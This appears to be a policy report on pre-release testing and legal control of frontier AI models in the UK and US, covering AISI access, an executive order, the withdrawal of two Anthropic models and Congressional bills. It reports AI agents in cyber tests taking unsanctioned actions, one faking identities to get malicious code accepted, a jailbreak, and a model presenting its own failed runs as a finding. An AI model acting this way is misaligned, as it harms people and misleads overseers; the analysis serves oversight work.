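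### What UK AISI receives by agreement

UK AISI tests closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs on 8 July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan said the institute had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from the three companies, but he could not confirm this for the first generation. The institute also tests models after release. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in all, according to a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025).

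Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular developer has taken part. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the kind of early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. In the reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister declined to give a "running commentary" on such tests. A developer can therefore skip a test without the public knowing, unless someone tells the press, as happened in September 2026.

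The institute's access can go well beyond a customer's. In late July 2026 it ran 122 cybersecurity tests of AI agents with internet access, having switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project.

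But UK AISI cannot insist on a particular model, a starting date, enough time, or the version that customers will receive. At the July hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard gave two examples of inadequate access. He said the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because the testing period was short.

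Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate these models. The minister pointed to the results in the models' safety cards, the documents developers publish with a model, and offered the committee more detail. Both accounts could be right, because a safety card can include results from a test that ended too early.

### The minister's case for voluntary access

Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory for the institute to have no statutory authority. Narayan, the minister, replied that no country, or at least none outside the United States, was getting models before release because a statute required it. Narayan added that the UK was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from all three companies, and attributed this to "state capacity", meaning that the institute tests well enough that developers want to work with it. Narayan therefore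 argued that the government should change the arrangement only if a statute would produce a better outcome, but did not rule out a statute "at some point".

The claim about other countries was weaker than it sounded. China was already assessing most public chatbots before release, though mainly for content, and the EU's power to demand access took effect less than four weeks after the hearing. But later events have somewhat supported Narayan, because the European Commission had not publicly used that power by early December, while the British institute had kept testing.

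Narayan also admitted that British access was "very tenuous". When Maynard said that Britain could not stop the models from being released, the minister agreed and added that it could not stop the release of capable models in China either. He concluded that the country had to prepare for such models instead of trying to contain them.

On this view, the main purpose of testing is to give a warning. UK AISI tells developers what it has found so that they can improve their safeguards. It also tells the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can start protecting critical infrastructure before attackers have the model. This system can work without a power to block releases, but it depends on getting models early, because a warning after release is worth much less.

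### The British government's position since July

Ministers have become more willing to talk about legislation. A year before the hearing, Clark (2025) answered a direct question about statutory powers for the institute without mentioning them, saying in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In September 2026 the government refused to back a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

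Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers, and the institute lost 17 days of access as a result. On 12 October, just after the reversal, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This wording accurately reflects Britain's need for consent from both.

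In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. Narayan used this example to argue for expert institutions as well as laws. However, the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and UK AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, has no such right.

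A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn from AI-related security incidents, with further legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power of access and of a power to halt a release. In mid-November UK AISI still relied on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this.

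### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the two older agreements had by then been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Donald Trump's AI action plan. A voluntary agreement can thus change when a new administration has different priorities.

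The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research. CAISI says it has carried out more than 40 evaluations. The number does not show how many used a version of the model without safeguards, how long they lasted, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

The public may now learn less about this work. Days after Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials who receive the results can still act on them, but customers, foreign governments and outside researchers cannot act on the results or check CAISI's methods.

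### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route for testing and gave an intelligence agency the central role in it. The order is mostly about defending computer systems against attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for Congress, describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

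Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.
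2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
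4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order provides no penalty for declining.

Under the order, the 30 days run before a model's release to the trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an article on the legal affairs site Just Security, points out that the government and a developer could keep a model within this group indefinitely, and that the order never defines a trusted partner. Officials reportedly first planned a 90-day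 period and cut it to 30 days to reassure the industry.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, so CAISI would handle any testing of that model under its agreements.

Because the benchmarks are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on federal standards. A foreign developer might also face trouble at home if it gave its model to an American intelligence agency. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but notes that export control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

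A developer also has little protection if officials depart from the process, because under section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the NSA kept a model for 45 days, the developer could stop cooperating but could not sue for breach of the order's 30-day limit.

The administration has not published the resulting framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore do not know when the 30-day period begins, whether officials can extend it, or what happens if it ends before the tests are finished.

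### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration showed what it could do to a developer that did not cooperate. The dispute concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government then appears to have been alarmed by a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It believed the jailbreak could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak.

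The Commerce Department issued its export control directive against foreign nationals on the evening of Friday 12 June, and both models stayed offline for everyone until 1 July.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that the rule about foreigners would do so. The official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its national security systems, which could happen within weeks. This explanation supports Transformer's argument, because it is a reason to keep the model from all possible attackers, including American ones. However, it comes from a single unnamed official, and the directive itself was about foreign nationals.

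The government did not base its decision on a formal test or an agreed threshold, according to Transformer. Businesses, universities and hospitals that had built services on the models lost access without warning. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The security concern may have been genuine, and the think tank accepts that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria, Anthropic's rivals and customers could not tell whether the government was acting on safety or continuing its dispute with the company.

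### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It released the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company said the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

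As in the executive order's process, a group of partners received the model first. But the agencies had not yet finished the framework, so the partners were chosen without written rules. In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at about 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them.

The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree to a 12-day delay. On the day of the executive order, it published its own policy paper on governing advanced AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it planned to push for mandatory evaluations, as Just Security reports. A company with those views might have accepted the delay even without a threat, especially if it hoped to influence the final rules.

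### Whether this amounts to licensing

According to the Center for American Progress, the US government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who can use them early, and when companies may release them. The think tank calls the framework "voluntary" in name only because companies need the government's approval in practice. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access or hold back a favoured company's competitor.

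Transformer also calls the result a bad licensing regime, because the government acts after a release and follows no fixed criteria. The comparison to licensing has since become common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

The administration gives a different account. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the policy as a way to advance innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The president refuses in the order to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry. On this account, OpenAI chose to grant a request, and the directive to Anthropic was an ordinary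 use of export control.

The law partly supports the administration. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit by executive order, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. It adds that the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. De Mooy agrees that no statute lets the government make companies hand over their models for this review, except possibly the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

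These positions are easier to reconcile if testing and release are considered separately. No statute lets federal officials demand a model for testing, but they can use export controls, which do have a statutory basis, to effectively take a model off the market. A developer that refuses a test therefore faces no fine, but it might be unable to sell its model for a few weeks. That could well be a greater threat than a fine to a company that earns most of its money from its newest model.

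"Licensing" describes that pressure well but the procedure poorly. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to work towards. The two cases also fell within a single month and do not establish that every later model has needed approval. The framework is not public, which makes it harder to tell.

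A voluntary scheme can also become hard to refuse even if the government makes no threats. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, customers and courts may come to treat participation as part of normal care. A company that stayed out would then have to explain why, particularly after an accident.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed a further agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

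A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The task force began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

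The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The task force and the companies agreed the dates on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

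A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor that it pays itself. None of the dated commitments gives a government tester access to a model, so the administration still depends on CAISI's agreements and the unpublished framework for that access.

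The dates may still be useful because an official, journalist or investor can ask on 1 January which auditor each company has hired and what the contract covers. A company that has publicly promised something by a set date will find it more awkward to give no answer than one that has made a general promise about safety. The task force could also repeat the threat that worked in June, though it has not said it would.

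### What agreement gains and what it risks

The strongest reason to prefer agreements to legal compulsion is that they can give evaluators early access to models. UK AISI tests models before release, whereas lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model still in testing. Agreements also allow tests to be arranged without a formal decision and the legal challenge that may follow. CAISI's agreements provide for tests in classified settings on models with reduced safeguards, which a court might hesitate to order.

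Developers may also be more candid when testing is voluntary. A company that risks a fine for an incorrect answer will want its lawyers to check what its engineers write. An engineer working with UK AISI has less to fear from mentioning that a safeguard failed the week before. It is difficult to measure how much more developers reveal, because hardly anyone sees both voluntary and compelled answers. But the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and developers have kept working with it.

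Requiring developers to allow tests might also delay products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no law requiring access to models, so such a requirement cannot explain its 7 per cent. At most, it might explain part of the difference between the UK and the EU, which also has many other rules that could delay releases.

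The White House's request in September was not the first interruption to British access. The export control directive in June applied to every foreign national, which on its face included the British testers. In July, the chair of the Commons committee said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models.

A developer can also limit access without refusing it, by delivering the model a week late or offering a version that differs from the one it will sell. This is harder to notice than a refusal, because the company still appears to be cooperating and the evaluator still has something to publish. An institute that depends on the company for the next model may be reluctant to complain. UK AISI could partly protect itself by stating in every report how long it had for testing, which version it tested, and what it requested but did not receive.

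Governments and developers can also bargain over access. Just Security argues that the largest developers have good reason to join a scheme run at officials' discretion, because they gain influence over its rules and the status of a trusted partner, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. The article cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early so that they would be well placed for designation. A government that wants access may be tempted to offer something in return, such as a softer approach to other regulation.

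However, the Anthropic case shows that compulsion can be just as open to favouritism if the law sets no criteria. The Commerce Department used a compulsory power, and outsiders still could not tell whether it had acted for safety reasons.

A statute would therefore have different effects in the two countries. The US government can already put great pressure on developers, most of which are American. A statute there would mainly add criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which would limit officials as much as companies.

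Britain has much less to bargain with. A statutory duty to provide access would make refusal illegal, and ministers could respond with a fine or a ban on sales. But a company under pressure from Washington might accept the fine, and a ban would deprive British hospitals, banks and cyber defenders of the model. Researchers told MPs in July that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The developer's government might already have kept the model out of the UK, in which case threatening to ban it would have no effect.

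Britain could legislate and still test under its existing agreements, using the legal power only when a developer refuses or provides too little. The European Commission took roughly this approach with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, sending formal requests only after their voluntary documents had fallen short. Developers might become more guarded with UK AISI, however, if they knew that what they told it could lead to an order. A separate regulator could hold the power instead, but UK AISI would then need clear rules on what it may pass on to that regulator.

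## Drafting a new power: the choices in current proposals

In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several laws that would let the federal government examine or stop AI models. None had passed by early December. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on the most advanced AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A draft that Anthropic circulated privately would make blocking a model harder.

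| Proposal | Who tests | Who may stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a licence | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Introduced in the House on 23 July; one sponsor has since revised it |
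| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A court, on the government's evidence | Not introduced |

The dates for SAFE and MONITOR come from their sponsors' announcements, which Targeted News Service carried. The July version of FRONTIER had sponsors from both parties and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

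### Who tests

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could see which models were in training and begin testing before a model was finished. Government staff can also hold the security clearances needed for tests involving classified weapons information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The government would still have to recruit enough specialists, which the EU's AI Office has found difficult.

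MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine a developer's safety work. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this model, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Freedman proposes a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Private bodies can also pay staff more than a government department can, and several might try different methods.

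The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a law might hold verifiers accountable. Applicants for a verifier's licence must submit their testing methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified prove to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

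The July text would require such a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A company that had spent $9 billion would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework.

Anthropic's draft requires less of evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators to separate them from developers.

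### When to test

The SAFE draft requires tests before a developer uses a model internally as well as before release. The best argument for this is that the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

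Internal use is hard to define. A developer produces many versions of a model during training, and its engineers try out a lot of them. Evaluators could not keep up if every version needed a test, but if they tested only the finished model, they would miss an earlier version that escaped. A drafter could require the test before a model first gets access to the company's network or to tools that work outside a closed test environment, because that is when it can start to do damage.

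MONITOR puts its checkpoint at release, which is a more clearly defined moment. A model tested just before release is also close to what customers will get. A checkpoint at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would cover models that are dangerous mainly because many people can use them.

A law can also have the government intervene only after a warning sign, which burdens developers the least. The July version of FRONTIER mostly works this way. The verifier judges the company's precautions as a whole, with access to unredacted records at any time, and does not have to clear each model before release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

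The AI Kill Switch Act deals with what happens after a warning. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies that broke the law could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

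This requirement would be useful alongside any of the other proposals, because an order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out quickly. But a developer cannot switch off copies that others have stolen or downloaded.

### Who may block a model, and on what proof

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

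The case for a court is that judges do not work for the president and must give reasons for their decisions. Anthropic has reason to care about this after the directive it received in June. A court can also act within days if the law requires it.

FRONTIER uses almost the same figures and also requires the risk to be imminent, but it lets an official act first. Under the July version, the procedure would run as follows:

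1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. This can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
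3. The Secretary can renew the final order only on a fresh finding, and must lift it earlier if the risk has passed or the developer has met the conditions set out in the order.
4. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

A provisional order followed directly by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion per violation over a year. Under EU law, a developer might find it worthwhile to pay the fine and keep a profitable model on sale, but this would make much less sense under FRONTIER.

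The word "imminent" is a problem in both proposals. A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to plan an attack, but it seldom shows that anyone is about to carry one out. A model also threatens few people until it is released or escapes. FRONTIER defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", so the government could argue that a planned release makes the danger impending. A developer would dispute that, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

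The SAFE draft seems to set a lower standard, since Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That standard suits test evidence better but leaves more to one official's judgement. A drafter could require less proof for a short suspension and much more for a long one. FRONTIER already does some of this, though 45 days is a long time to keep a model offline on a preliminary view.

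Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

### Approval before release

MONITOR would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Similarly, a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

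Approval and blocking powers differ most when officials do nothing. If a regulator is overworked or undecided, a model that needs approval stays off the market, but one that the regulator can only block gets released. Approval is therefore safer when a mistake would be irreversible, as with published weights. A blocking power is better suited to models that the developer can change or withdraw after release.

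A deadline can make an approval rule less strict. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a blueprint in which a developer could release a model if CAISI had not finished testing it in time. The Institute points out that such a checkpoint is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with new models. A developer might also benefit from answering the testers slowly, so time they spend waiting for the developer should not count toward the deadline.

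The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in July 2026 for a UK regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. No British bill contains this proposal. Conditions would let a regulator respond to a moderate risk, for instance by allowing a developer to release a model only to customers whose identity it has checked. They may suit Britain better than a ban, because a company that can still sell there has more reason to cooperate. But a regulator can only enforce conditions if it can check compliance after release.

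### Whether safety standards bind

Under the SAFE draft, the government would set safety standards that models would have to meet. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Supporters of binding standards, including the coalition that wrote to the Senate, argue that companies cannot be trusted to write the rules for their own products. The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to write good standards. A standard based on today's tests might soon become outdated, and companies might train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. The SAFE draft partly meets this objection by leaving the standards to an agency, which can revise them more easily than Congress can amend a law.

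FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, and verifiers would then judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million, so a model with $5 billion in expected benefits would easily pass. Many people would still want protection against such an accident, especially if they received few of the benefits.

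The July text also uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. The official could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

A legislature can also rely on liability, which makes a developer pay for harm afterwards. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft by Senate negotiators included a general duty of care for AI companies. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Liability gives companies a reason to guard against dangers that no standard mentions, but it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

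### When duties begin

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures, including most of the duties on developers, would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. The July version of FRONTIER would give officials 180 days to write the main rules and require companies to publish their safety frameworks a year after the law passes.

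Some delay is reasonable because the regulator has to hire staff and consult on its rules, and companies need to know what the rules require. But some duties don't need a detailed rule first. Congress could require incident reports and access for CAISI within weeks, and leave the safety standards until later.

It would help if the testing body were already established in law. The Commerce Secretary set up CAISI in its present form, and a later secretary could reorganise it. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and putting CAISI into law would not automatically give it the right to demand a model.

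Timing also matters if a federal law replaces state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Its summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. Developers prefer a single set of rules. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that an earlier draft, otherwise the best federal proposal yet, would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. The current versions of SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER leave stronger state laws in place. A drafter who overrides state laws should keep them in force until the federal duties begin.

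### Objections to a compulsory checkpoint

#### It can become a political tool

A government that controls release can put pressure on a company without refusing approval. It can delay a critic's model by a month while a friendlier company launches first, or hint that approval would come sooner if the model gave different answers about politics. The company may not complain publicly because it will need approval for its next model too. Evaluators inside the company would also give officials an early view of its plans. A president might gain more from misusing such a power as AI becomes more important.

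The main reply is that the US government already has much of this power, as it showed in June, and uses it without published rules. The group Protect Democracy has sued federal agencies over the secrecy of their testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A statute could require published criteria and written reasons, and let a court overturn a decision. The July version of FRONTIER would also send every emergency order to Congress and make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

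That last rule is valuable but easy to get around. An administration could say it was restricting a model for another reason, such as foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and use export control again. A law meant to prevent political misuse would have to limit those other powers as well. Even then, a short suspension could spoil a product launch before a court had heard the case, so the court should be able to rule within days.

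#### Delay has costs

Delaying releases holds back useful models as well as dangerous ones. Programmers need the best models to find and repair security holes, and hospitals may lose months of better diagnosis. Attackers may not have to wait, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones in hacking skills. A long review of an American model could let attackers catch up with defenders. If a model is the best available for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time.

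These costs are a good reason to keep tests short, but they do not justify having none. Evaluators inside a company can do much of their work during training, when it delays nobody. A regulator can also allow early release to organisations that protect important computer systems while it finishes testing the version for the general public. The US government informally arranged something like this in 2026. The regulator would need fair rules for choosing the early users, because they gain a commercial advantage.

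#### Secrets may leak

Evaluators who work with several developers would learn about unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses at competing companies. One careless or dishonest evaluator could do more damage than a spy at a single company, and evaluators would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that mandatory audits and data sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups answered that having no independent verifiers would be riskier.

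A drafter can reduce the danger without giving up the tests. Evaluators can work on the developer's machines, so that no copy of the weights leaves the building, and take away only their results. The July version of FRONTIER requires a secure method for sending reports to the government and rules to protect trade secrets. Evaluators will still remember what they learned, so a law could also bar them from joining one of the developer's competitors for a year or two. That would make evaluators harder to recruit, and the government would probably have to pay them more.

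## Testing a model before release and reading the result

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one. The bills before Congress and the EU's power to evaluate models are both based on the assumption that a test can show whether a model is dangerous.

### From a threat to a score

Evaluators start with a threat. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government listed four areas to test: misuse such as cybercrime or chemical weapons, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Each area is too vague to test directly. To find out whether a model could help criminals hack into a company, evaluators need a set of tasks with results that someone can check.

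In April 2026, UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score because the player either finds the text or does not. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

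These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines. The AI Security Institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18.

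The three successes show what the model can do alone, and the 18 steps show roughly how far it gets before it needs help. An attacker with moderate skills might be able to supply the missing step.

Evaluators also need something to compare a score with. The 20-hour estimate compares the model with people. Comparing a model with other models is easier, and CAISI did this in April 2026 when it put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. But that gap does not show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is dangerous. If the leading models were already dangerous eight months earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro is dangerous too.

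A regulator needs a threshold, meaning a result that obliges someone to act. For the network test, it could be one complete takeover without human help. Officials should set the threshold before the test, because a developer that has seen the score can argue for a threshold just above it.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score can come from a badly designed test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text the models could produce too low, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Human evaluators can make the same mistake.

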